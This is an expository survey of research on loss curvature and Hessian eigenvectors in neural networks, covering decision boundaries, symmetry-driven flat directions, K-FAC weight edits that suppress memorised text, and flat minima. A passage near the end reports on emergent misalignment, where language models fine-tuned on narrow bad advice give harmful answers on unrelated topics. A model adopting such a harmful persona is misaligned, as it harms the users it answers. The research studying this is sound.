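Most of the experiments used five artificial data sets with two to four classes and only two inputs, so the decision boundary could be drawn in a plane. The networks had about 100,000 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. At each point of the plane, Sabanayagam and colleagues computed the "reinforcing gradient", which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters when the network's own prediction replaces the true label. They then computed the cosine between this gradient and each of the Hessian's top five eigenvectors.

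For the leading eigenvectors, the cosine was usually close to 1 or −1 along the boundary, and its sign flipped from one side to the other. Random directions reached cosines of only about 0.01. In the simplest case, with one input and five training points, the boundary was two points and the Hessian had two large eigenvalues. The top eigenvector matched the gradients around the right-hand point, and the second matched those around the left-hand point. With three clusters of data in the plane, the top two eigenvectors matched the gradients along the borders between different pairs of clusters. The top eigenvector usually corresponded to the section where the two classes came closest together, as the factor $p(1-p)$ would suggest.

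The cosine's change of sign, which Sabanayagam and colleagues consider more informative than its exact values, follows largely from the definition. The predicted label switches at the boundary, so the reinforcing gradient is a multiple of $\nabla s$ on one side and of $-\nabla s$ on the other. Its cosine with any fixed direction therefore changes sign there, unless that direction is perpendicular to $\nabla s$. Even random directions sometimes traced the boundary faintly. The size of the cosine is stronger evidence, because it was about a hundred times larger for the top eigenvectors than for random directions.

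The top eigenvectors of a Hessian computed from only one class's training examples traced just the boundary enclosing that class. The main result also held for different activation functions and layer widths, and for four optimisers. The alignment extended far from the boundary with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but quickly fell to zero with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

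The evidence from images is weaker. The networks classified three or four kinds of digit, with a few hundred images of each. Because a boundary in a 784-dimensional pixel space can't be plotted directly, the researchers arranged the images in a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, and coloured them by alignment. The pattern resembled the one in the artificial data, but the researchers call this analysis "non-rigorous" because the clusters in a t-SNE plot don't necessarily match the network's boundary.

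### How many steep directions a boundary needs

Earlier studies found that the number of large eigenvalues roughly equals the number of classes, or one fewer. The example with two boundary points suggests a different rule, because it has two classes and two large eigenvalues. To test whether the shape of the boundary matters, Sabanayagam and colleagues trained networks on the same three-class data from different starting weights. Ordinary starting weights gave a simple boundary and two large eigenvalues, while weights first trained on random labels gave a much more convoluted boundary and more large eigenvalues.

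They also measured the share of eigenvectors whose average absolute cosine with the training gradients exceeded about 0.01. The share was 5.5 per cent after ordinary training and 15.6 per cent after the random-label start. For the digits 0, 1 and 7, the shares were 3.7 and 10.9 per cent. On the three-class data, the trace of the Hessian was 0.176 after ordinary training and 0.003 after the random-label start, so the network with the convoluted boundary was in the flatter minimum.

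The count does not match the pieces of the boundary one for one, and it can miss complexity far from the training data. On a four-class data set, large starting weights produced a visibly more complicated boundary where there were few training points, but the share of aligned eigenvectors rose only from 5.3 to 5.9 per cent, within the variation between runs. This is because $H$ is a sum over training examples only, so a bend in the boundary where there are none adds no curvature.

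### Moving the weights of a larger classifier

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, tested the steep directions by moving a network's weights along them. The network, a standard image classifier called ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. They repeatedly changed the weights along a combination of the top nine eigenvectors, chosen to help the weakest classes. Accuracy on cats rose from 68.6 to 76.1 per cent and accuracy on horses fell from 90.5 to 84.0, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.7. Moving the boundaries between classes should produce this kind of trade-off. The top eigenvector alone helped cats, frogs and dogs and hurt planes and horses, so it did not correspond to a single class.

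As a control, they took 20 steps, with a total length of 2.0, at right angles to the top nine eigenvectors. No class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. They infer that the information separating the classes lies in those nine directions, but the control is too weak to support this. The walk began in a random direction, and a random direction in 23.6 million dimensions has almost no component along any nine given directions. Judging by the eigenvalues they report, movement along the steep directions would have added only about 0.0002 to the loss even if the walk had not been restricted to avoid them.

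Another experiment by Vigna and Bontemps suggests that directions outside the top nine can affect individual classes. They trained the adjusted network further, keeping every gradient at right angles to the top nine eigenvectors, and accuracy on cats fell from 76.1 to 71.0 per cent. They attribute the fall to the steep directions turning during training, since they recomputed the eigenvectors only once per pass through the data.

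### Whether one eigenvector is one feature

If two eigenvectors have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the Hessian can rotate them by a large angle within the plane they span. When the eigenvalues are exactly equal, any rotation of the pair within that plane gives an equally valid pair.

*Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracks the top Hessian eigenvectors of a small network over 100,000 training steps. The data were MNIST digits and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. As a baseline, the paper compares the top eigenvectors of separate untrained networks, which had an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. With SGD, the top eigenvector gradually settled and stayed closer to its earlier directions than this baseline. With Adam, it kept drifting until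 it had almost no overlap with its earlier directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains for low loss throughout a small ball around the current parameters, fell in between. The difference between SGD and Adam held across learning rates and batch sizes, except when each step used the whole data set.

*Hessian Inertia in Neural Networks*, by Bao, Bietti and colleagues, reported earlier that top eigenvectors tend not to move much during training. The newer results partly agree with this for SGD but not for Adam. Under Adam, the top eigenvector also became concentrated on the equivalent of about ten of the network's roughly 90,000 parameters, while under SGD it remained spread over many.

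The space spanned by several eigenvectors can be more stable than any one of them. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, measured how far such a space rotates relative to how far the parameters move. Without this correction, any space looks stable when the training steps are small. In two small networks with ten classes, only the space of the top nine eigenvectors was consistently stable. Smaller sets probably rotated within it, and larger sets added unstable directions.

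The space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors represents contrasts between classes. It almost coincides with the space spanned by ten vectors, each of which is the average loss gradient for one class minus the average over all examples. Weighted by class size, these vectors sum to zero, so at most nine are independent. In a deeper network with batch normalisation, which standardises values inside the network, the match between the two spaces fell to about 0.6 and the eigenvectors' space was no longer stable.

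Reading one eigenvector as one feature is therefore unsafe, especially after training with Adam. Even when the decision boundary is fixed, the way it is split among the top eigenvectors can vary. In one wide-margin network that Sabanayagam and colleagues trained, a single top eigenvector covered almost the whole boundary, while in another, two shared it. The space of class contrasts is safer to interpret, but only in networks where it is stable.

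### Where the near-zero eigenvalues come from

Nine directions are a tiny part of parameter space, and most of the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces these small eigenvalues to approximate symmetries of ReLU networks. In a linear network, mixing the hidden values gives many exactly flat directions. ReLU neurons break most of these symmetries, but only weakly.

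To show this, they studied neurons that multiply negative values by $1-\varepsilon$. The network is linear at $\varepsilon=0$ and an ordinary ReLU network at $\varepsilon=1$. Along a former symmetry direction, the output changes at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Curvature averages the square of this rate, so it grows as $\varepsilon^2$. In a small two-layer network, almost all the eigenvalues that started at zero followed this rule up to $\varepsilon=1$.

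They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, where it reached about 53 per cent test accuracy. For comparison, they copied its weights into a network without the ReLUs, which is equivalent to a single matrix from inputs to class scores. The ten scores have only nine degrees of freedom, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also whitened the data so that the 100 combinations of pixels that vary most have equal variance and the others have much less. The comparison network should therefore have $100\times9=900$ curved directions and 409,980 flat ones. Of the flat directions, 383,232 are symmetries, and the other 26,748 are flat only because the corresponding pixel combinations hardly vary in the data.

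The 900 steepest directions of the ReLU network lay almost entirely within the predicted curved space, apart from nine outliers that extended partly into the flat space. A random direction would have 99.8 per cent of its squared length in the flat space. The 5,000 steepest directions covered about 95 per cent of the curved space on whitened data and 88 per cent on the original data, compared with about 1.2 per cent for 5,000 random directions.

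Kühn and Rosenow conclude that the remaining 405,880 directions lie almost entirely in the flat space, but they inferred this without measuring it. They computed only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, compared them with the 900 curved directions and obtained the flat share by subtraction. The inference about the remaining directions is correct on average but adds little support for the theory. Because the curved space has only 900 dimensions, those directions would average at least 99.8 per cent in the flat space regardless of how the first 5,000 were oriented. The theory's main support is that only a small share of the steepest directions lies in the flat space.

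Curvature grows with the variance of the inputs a direction involves, so a former symmetry direction can have a large eigenvalue if it acts on pixel combinations that vary a lot. Accordingly, the overlap on the original data changed gradually, with no sharp break at the 900th eigenvalue. Depth also makes the steepest directions overlap more with the flat space. In an artificial test with an extra layer, these directions had about 20 per cent of their squared length in the flat space, compared with nearly zero in the shallower network.

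If this account is right, most near-zero eigenvalues in such a network exist because different weights compute almost the same function, not because the network has learned unnecessary features. At least 384 of the symmetries hold exactly in the ReLU network: 256 rescale hidden neurons and 128 shift all ten scores equally. Moving the weights along the others can change the network's function, and a small eigenvalue limits that change only on average over the training data.

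### Boundary directions and attributions

None of these experiments scored input features. At a boundary point, the gradient attribution $\partial s/\partial x$ is perpendicular to the boundary and shows which inputs the classifier responds to there. A steep eigenvector shows how the boundary would move if the parameters changed along it, and that movement can involve quite different inputs.

Consider a classifier with score difference $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and four training points, $(1,3)$, $(1,-3)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, whose class depends only on the sign of $x_1$. If training starts from zero weights, $w_1$ grows and $w_2$ stays at zero by symmetry. When $w_1$ reaches 2, the Hessian is

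$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.105&0\\0&0.945\end{pmatrix},$$

so the steepest direction changes $w_2$ alone. The boundary is the line $x_1=0$, where $\nabla s=(0,x_2)$. The cosine between this gradient and the top eigenvector is exactly 1 or −1 everywhere on the boundary except at the origin, where the gradient is zero. Yet the classifier ignores $x_2$, so the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give it a score of zero on every input. A step along the steepest direction would tilt the boundary and make the classifier start using $x_2$.

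## Separating memorised text from reasoning by curvature in language models

In the image classifiers of the previous section, almost all Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero, mostly because of approximate symmetries. Some flat directions might still hold something the network needs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this in language models by deleting the flattest components of the weights. The edited models largely stopped reciting passages of their training text but kept most of their ability to reason. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. One of its researchers, Lucius Bushnaq, also helped derive the 2022 link between curvature and independent features.

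### Estimating the curvature of a weight matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Merullo and colleagues edit these matrices. A matrix $W$ with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its Hessian has 40 million rows and columns and is far too large to compute. They therefore use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

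For one token, let $a$ be the list of values entering $W$ and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the values leaving it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_ia_j$. A rank-one component of $W$ has the form $uv^{\top}$, which measures how much of the pattern $v$ is in the input and adds that amount of the pattern $u$ to the output. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the curvature along this component is

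$$E\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big],$$

provided that the target token in the loss is drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. With cross-entropy, it equals the first term of the earlier chain-rule formula for the Hessian. Because the model supplies the targets, the calculation needs text but no labels.

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages,

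$$E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\,E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]=(u^{\top}Gu)(v^{\top}Av),$$

where $G=E[gg^{\top}]$ and $A=E[aa^{\top}]$ are tables of average products like the one in the linear model. The approximate curvature matrix is the Kronecker product $G\otimes A$, which contains every product of an entry of $G$ with an entry of $A$. If $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then the eigenvectors of $G\otimes A$ are the components $u_iv_j^{\top}$ and their eigenvalues are $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Two matrices of manageable size therefore give all 40 million directions.

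The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text, recording $a$ and $g$ at each matrix, and form $A$ and $G$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$.
3. Write $W$ as a sum of components $C_{ij}u_iv_j^{\top}$, where $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$.
4. Rank the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, keep them from the top until their products reach a chosen share of the total, and set the remaining $C_{ij}$ to zero.

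### A two-by-two example

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the recorded text gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so $A$ has eigenvalue 4 for their sum, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and eigenvalue 1 for their difference, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. $G$ has eigenvalue 3 for the first output and 1 for the second. Pairing each eigenvector of $A$ with each eigenvector of $G$ gives four components.

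| Component | Curvature $\lambda\mu$ | Running share of total | Coefficient $C$ | $\tfrac12\lambda\mu C^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to first output | 12 | 60% | 2.83 | 48 |
| Sum to second output | 4 | 80% | 1.41 | 4 |
| Difference to first output | 3 | 95% | 1.41 | 3 |
| Difference to second output | 1 | 100% | 2.83 | 4 |

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the edit keeps the first three components and deletes the last, which leaves

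$$W_{\text{edited}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The common input $(1,1)$ still produces $(4,2)$. The rarer input $(1,-1)$ now produces $(2,0)$ instead of $(2,4)$, so it has lost only its effect on the second output. At the 60 per cent threshold that Merullo and colleagues use for language models, only the first component would remain.

The last column estimates how much the loss rises if the component is deleted, treating the loss as quadratic. By this estimate, deleting the third component raises the loss least. Deleting the flattest component raises it more because that component has a larger coefficient, so removing it changes the weights more. The ranking by $\lambda\mu$ leaves out the coefficient. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to reproduce the method, proposes ranking by $\lambda\mu C^2$ instead. It gives a plan and the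 original figures as targets, but no measurements of its own.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research linked memorisation to steep directions. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) proposed measuring how far a network has memorised a training example by the curvature of the loss around that example. The intuition is that a network which has stored one exact example fails on it after a small disturbance, whereas a general rule tolerates some error. Merullo and colleagues accept this for individual examples but argue that the relationship reverses when curvature is averaged over the data.

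Suppose there are 10,000 training examples. A shared direction has curvature 1 on every example, so its average curvature is 1. Each example also has a private direction, at right angles to all the others, with curvature 100 on that example and 0 elsewhere. A private direction therefore has 100 times the shared direction's curvature on its own example, but its average curvature is $100/10{,}000=0.01$, a hundredth of the shared direction's. Private directions are flat only on average, like the parameter for a very rare word in the opening section.

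Strictly, averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average", but every term in the average is a square, so none can offset another. The dilution depends on the passages using different directions. If 1,000 memorised passages all used the same direction, its average curvature in this example would be 10, and the edit would keep that direction.

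K-FAC makes rarely used components look even flatter than they are. If a component matters on one token in a thousand, with $u\cdot g$ and $v\cdot a$ both equal to 1 on that token and 0 on all others, its true curvature is 0.001, but the product of averages is $0.001\times0.001$, or one millionth. A component active on every token gets the correct value of 1. This distortion helps the edit find rarely used components, but it makes the eigenvalues a poor guide to their actual curvature.

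The first half of the argument, that single memorised examples are sharp, rests partly on work by Garg and colleagues, who measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. Merullo and colleagues mention this difference in a footnote and consider it unimportant to their point, but a network can be sensitive to its weights without being equally sensitive to its input. The evidence is mixed even for input curvature. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained image generators until they began to reproduce their training images. The average input curvature over the training images rose as copying became common, and when copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the rest. But once the model was copying every image, an image's curvature did not predict how often it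 appeared.

The second half of this claim has more direct evidence. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate different input directions in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data. At the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of these directions about 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did. Ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorised text did.

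### Recitation after the edit

To find memorised passages, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 48 tokens exactly. They collected 1,000 passages that matched, used half to tune the methods and kept half for testing. A second test used 512 historical quotations that were not used in tuning. The model could complete the last eight tokens of each quotation.

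They compared the K-FAC edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off, raising the loss on those passages while keeping it low on other text. The other method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into rank-one components and deletes the smallest, without using data or curvature. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well each model still predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

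| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

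All three methods stop most recitation of training passages, but BalancedSubnet works poorly on quotations that were not on its list. Its gap with K-FAC on these quotations widens when completions with at least three quarters of the tokens correct are counted. By that standard, the 7B model still completes 79.0 per cent of the quotations after BalancedSubnet and 23.8 per cent after K-FAC. This is the best evidence that flatness is a feature of memorised text in general, not only of the passages used for tuning.

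The K-FAC edit raises perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, which adds about 0.18 to the average loss per token. BalancedSubnet raises perplexity slightly more, but it keeps the model's ranking of likely next tokens closer to the original on ordinary text, scoring 0.97 against K-FAC's 0.91 on a measure where 1 means no change. After a memorised prompt, the BalancedSubnet model often repeats one word over and over, while the K-FAC model usually continues with coherent text that differs from the source.

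The edited 7B model still recites some memorised text, correctly continuing the opening of the United States Constitution and completing a well-known verse from Matthew. This fits the averaging argument, since text quoted in many documents would contribute to many terms of the average, but a handful of printed samples are too few to establish it. Suppressed passages can also partly return. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, the average length of exactly matching text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens with K-FAC and from 4.6 to 9.8 with BalancedSubnet. They do not claim to have removed the memories and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

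### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit affects other abilities to different degrees. On the benchmarks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the 7B model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original accuracy in logical reasoning. It kept 93 to 99 per cent on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer, and 74 to 86 per cent on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights. It kept 66 to 74 per cent in mathematics.

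| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The K-FAC edit suppresses recitation more broadly than the supervised method, but does much more damage to facts and arithmetic. The logic results vary more than the headline range suggests. In the full results, accuracy on logical-deduction puzzles rose from 56.4 to 60.8 per cent with three objects but fell from 32.8 to 30.4 per cent with seven. On a task about following directions, it fell from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent. The 106 per cent figure comes from Boolean expressions, where the edited model answered 12 more questions correctly out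 of 250.

The damage from editing can be narrow. In a problem about the total number of sheep in three flocks, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word up to $20+80+160$, but gave 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on mathematics questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26 per cent.

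Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 per cent of its original value for matching companies to their chief executives, but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. The ranking of facts by rarity is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if a component's average curvature reflects how much of the text the model uses it for.

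A flat component does not necessarily store memorised material. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic losses may occur either because the model memorised individual sums or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that ordinary text seldom requires. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, average curvature is a poor guide to which components matter for a single prediction. When the model completes a memorised quotation, for example, the components that determine the next word can be among the flattest in the matrix.

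The results also matter for methods that write new information into flat directions. *CrispEdit (2026)* uses K-FAC to confine updates to low-curvature directions, so that a language model can learn corrections without losing its existing abilities. The average loss can be small even if an update damages recall of rare facts or arithmetic, so evaluations of these methods need to test those abilities separately.

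### The same edit in an image classifier

Random labels make memorisation easier to identify because no general rule predicts them. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on ImageNet photographs after randomising 10 per cent of the labels. They then edited the first and last of its twelve MLP blocks, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature.

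Before the edit, the network gave the wrong training label for 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5 per cent, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. A network trained without any random labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the edit restored a little under half of the accuracy lost because of them. Deleting small singular values instead removed just as much memorisation but raised accuracy only to 67.8 per cent.

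Here, deleting flat components improved generalisation. The edit removes components whose curvature was already low and does not show whether the remaining curvature is large or small, so it does not make the edited network a flatter minimum in the sense of the earlier sections.

### How much of the result depends on curvature

The SVD results are the main reason for caution. In the 7B model, K-FAC left 3.4 per cent of the 500 test passages intact and SVD left 3.0 per cent, a difference of two passages. On the quotations the difference was about seven out of 512, and SVD had the better perplexity. Among the language models, K-FAC has a clear advantage only in the 1B model, where 27.7 per cent of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6 per cent under SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular directions of a trained matrix may line up with the steep ones, so that SVD would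 be a crude way of ranking by curvature, but they did not measure the alignment.

The method also needs supervision, even though its curvature estimate uses no labels. To choose which layers to edit and how much to keep, the researchers tried combinations of up to three of the model's 32 layers, with thresholds from 60 to 90 per cent, and checked the effect on passages they knew to be memorised. Layers 23 to 25 worked best. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the method "not yet mature" and expresses hope that statistics of the data alone could one day replace this search.

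Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Their networks were small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher information exactly, so their results do not depend on the K-FAC approximation. Their main network, a ResNet-20, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training set, trained the network to match every label, and then kept only a layer's steepest directions.

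In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30 per cent. In the last layer, accuracy on the two sets rose together, and no cut-off separated them. The method may therefore work only with the right choice of layers in the language model.

Mislabelled photographs were harder to separate than noise images. The researchers changed 10 per cent of the labels and estimated curvature either from correctly labelled images alone or from a sample of the whole training set. With the correctly labelled images, keeping the steep directions across the whole network favoured the true labels over the memorised ones. With the full sample, this separation disappeared across the network but remained in some individual layers. The researchers also measured which images contributed to the curvature of each direction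 in the first layer. Photographs contributed most to the steep directions and noise images to the flat ones, as the averaging argument predicts, but correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to all directions. A mislabelled photograph of a cat still shows fur and ears, so it probably activates many of the same early directions as other photographs of cats.

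Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on a family of regression problems, then kept only the steep directions in one MLP block. This made the model worse on the problems it had memorised and better on new ones, where it recovered about half of the performance it had lost by training too long. The same edit in any of the other blocks made it worse on both.

They explain the trade-off with a linear model. Suppose $r$ inputs are informative and $d$ are random numbers that merely identify each of the $n$ training examples, like a barcode. Some labels are wrong, and least squares partly fits these errors with the barcode inputs. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label errors, deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on clean new data by

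$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}.$$

With 10 informative inputs and 300 barcode inputs, the gain is $0.44\sigma^2$ for 1,000 examples but only $0.03\sigma^2$ for 10,000. But a real edit has to find the barcode directions from their low curvature. The barcode inputs have variance 1, and in the smaller data set an informative input with variance below about 1.55 gets mixed up with them. Deleting the flattest directions then removes useful information along with the noise. The language model's loss in arithmetic could come partly from removing weak but useful signals like these, although nobody has shown this.

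### A persona trait along steep directions

If rarely used information lies along flat directions, a trait that influences every answer should lie along steep ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) partially tests this idea. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on narrow bad advice, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of author it is imitating, and the training shifts this persona. The strongest form of this explanation predicts a flat direction along which the persona could change without increasing the loss.

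Nadaf looked for a degenerate minimum in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. The study extracted eight shared "persona directions" from the weight changes of three published versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, then measured how a behavioural loss grows with distance along them. The growth exponent is 2 at an ordinary minimum and higher at a degenerate one, such as the $w^4$ of the earlier example. The exponent was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random directions. The procedure correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial case.

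An exponent of 2 does not rule out very low curvature, so the size of the curvature matters too. The total curvature over the eight persona directions was 6.92 times that of a matched random set. It was also more concentrated, in the equivalent of 3.55 directions compared with 7.12 for the random set. The flattest persona direction had higher curvature than the flattest random one.

This agrees with the averaging argument but does not confirm it. In a large network a random direction usually has almost no curvature, so a direction can be seven times as steep as a random one and still fall far short of the top eigenvalues. The result may also be due to how the directions were chosen. Fine-tuning tends to move weights where the loss responds strongly, so directions taken from any fine-tuned model might be steep. Nadaf did not compare them with directions from harmless fine-tuning, which would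 have tested this.

The evidence that the persona matters comes from the model's activations, the values passed between its layers, rather than its weights. Nadaf identified a set of directions in these activations and removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding the same directions to the original model produced a share of up to 45.4 per cent. The narrow behaviour being trained also disappeared, so the removal may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character. Nadaf treats the activation directions and the steep weight directions as two aspects of one structure, but did not measure whether they overlap.

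### Curvature over a steering vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the steep components are the ones to delete, which seems to be the opposite of what Merullo and colleagues found. They studied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations at one layer. The vector is usually the average difference between activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. On many inputs, this vector pushes the model away from that behaviour.

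Their "steering Hessian" contains the second derivatives of a loss with respect to this vector, which has 3,584 or 4,096 entries depending on the model. The weights stay fixed. The loss is the negative log-probability of one token that signals the desired behaviour, averaged over 12 prompts. For each vector, they steered with only the part lying along the 15 steepest directions. That part made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length.

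They did this for 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers. In every combination, the model favoured the token for the opposite behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs. This rate does not subtract the model's preference before steering, so it may overstate how often the steep part caused the reversal. In a comparison of longer generated texts, which avoids this problem, deleting the steep part from the usual vector improved steering in all 25 combinations tested.

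The two edits do not conflict, because their curvatures measure different things. K-FAC averages over millions of tokens of ordinary text, so the model's predictions on much of that text depend on the steep weight components. The steering Hessian measures how strongly the later layers amplify a change in activations when the goal is one particular token. Azizi and colleagues argue that this amplification varies unpredictably between inputs, so a change along a steep direction has a large effect whose sign is unreliable.

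## Flatness and generalisation when a network is rescaled

The edits in the previous section rank directions within one trained network. An older claim, that a network in a flatter minimum does better on new data, compares whole minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the claim its best-known form in *Flat Minima* (1997), after a first version in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and designed a training algorithm to look for one.

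Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based their argument on description length. Writing down a trained network requires specifying each weight to some number of binary digits. If the curvature along a weight is $\lambda$, an error of up to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$ in that weight raises the loss by no more than about $\varepsilon$. A weight with a quarter of the curvature tolerates twice the error, so it needs one digit fewer. A network in a flat minimum therefore has a short description, which leaves little room for storing chance details of the training data. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out, they wanted the minimum to be equally flat for every weight as well as flat overall.

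Interest revived with experiments on batch size, the number of training examples that each step of stochastic gradient descent averages over. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues found that larger batches led to sharper minima and larger errors on new data, according to *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026). They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss there. Since batch size affected both sharpness and error, the correlation between them could not show that sharpness caused the errors.

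### The shifted-copy argument

The usual explanation assumes that the loss on new data is the training loss moved slightly sideways. *ZENITH* (2026) writes the assumption out as $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\approx L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*+\Delta)$ for some small shift $\Delta$. The quadratic approximation of the loss then gives

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)-L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*)\lesssim\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

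Halving the largest eigenvalue halves this bound only if the shift has the same length at both minima, which the argument does not guarantee. The test loss also need not be a shifted copy of the training loss. In the linear model with a duplicated input, for example, the training loss has a ridge, while the loss on new data has a single minimum.

### A network with two weights

Take the network $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ with one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. With both weights positive, the fit is exact whenever $w_1w_2=1$, and the Hessian there is

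$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvalue is always 0 and the other is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is also the trace.

| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Trace | Steepest direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | $(0.71,0.71)$ | $(0.71,-0.71)$ |
| $(10,0.1)$ | 100.01 | $(0.01,1.00)$ | $(1.00,-0.01)$ |
| $(0.1,10)$ | 100.01 | $(1.00,0.01)$ | $(0.01,-1.00)$ |

All three settings compute $\max(0,x)$, so their predictions and attributions are identical, as with any parameter symmetry. However, two of them are fifty times as sharp as the third when sharpness is measured by the trace.

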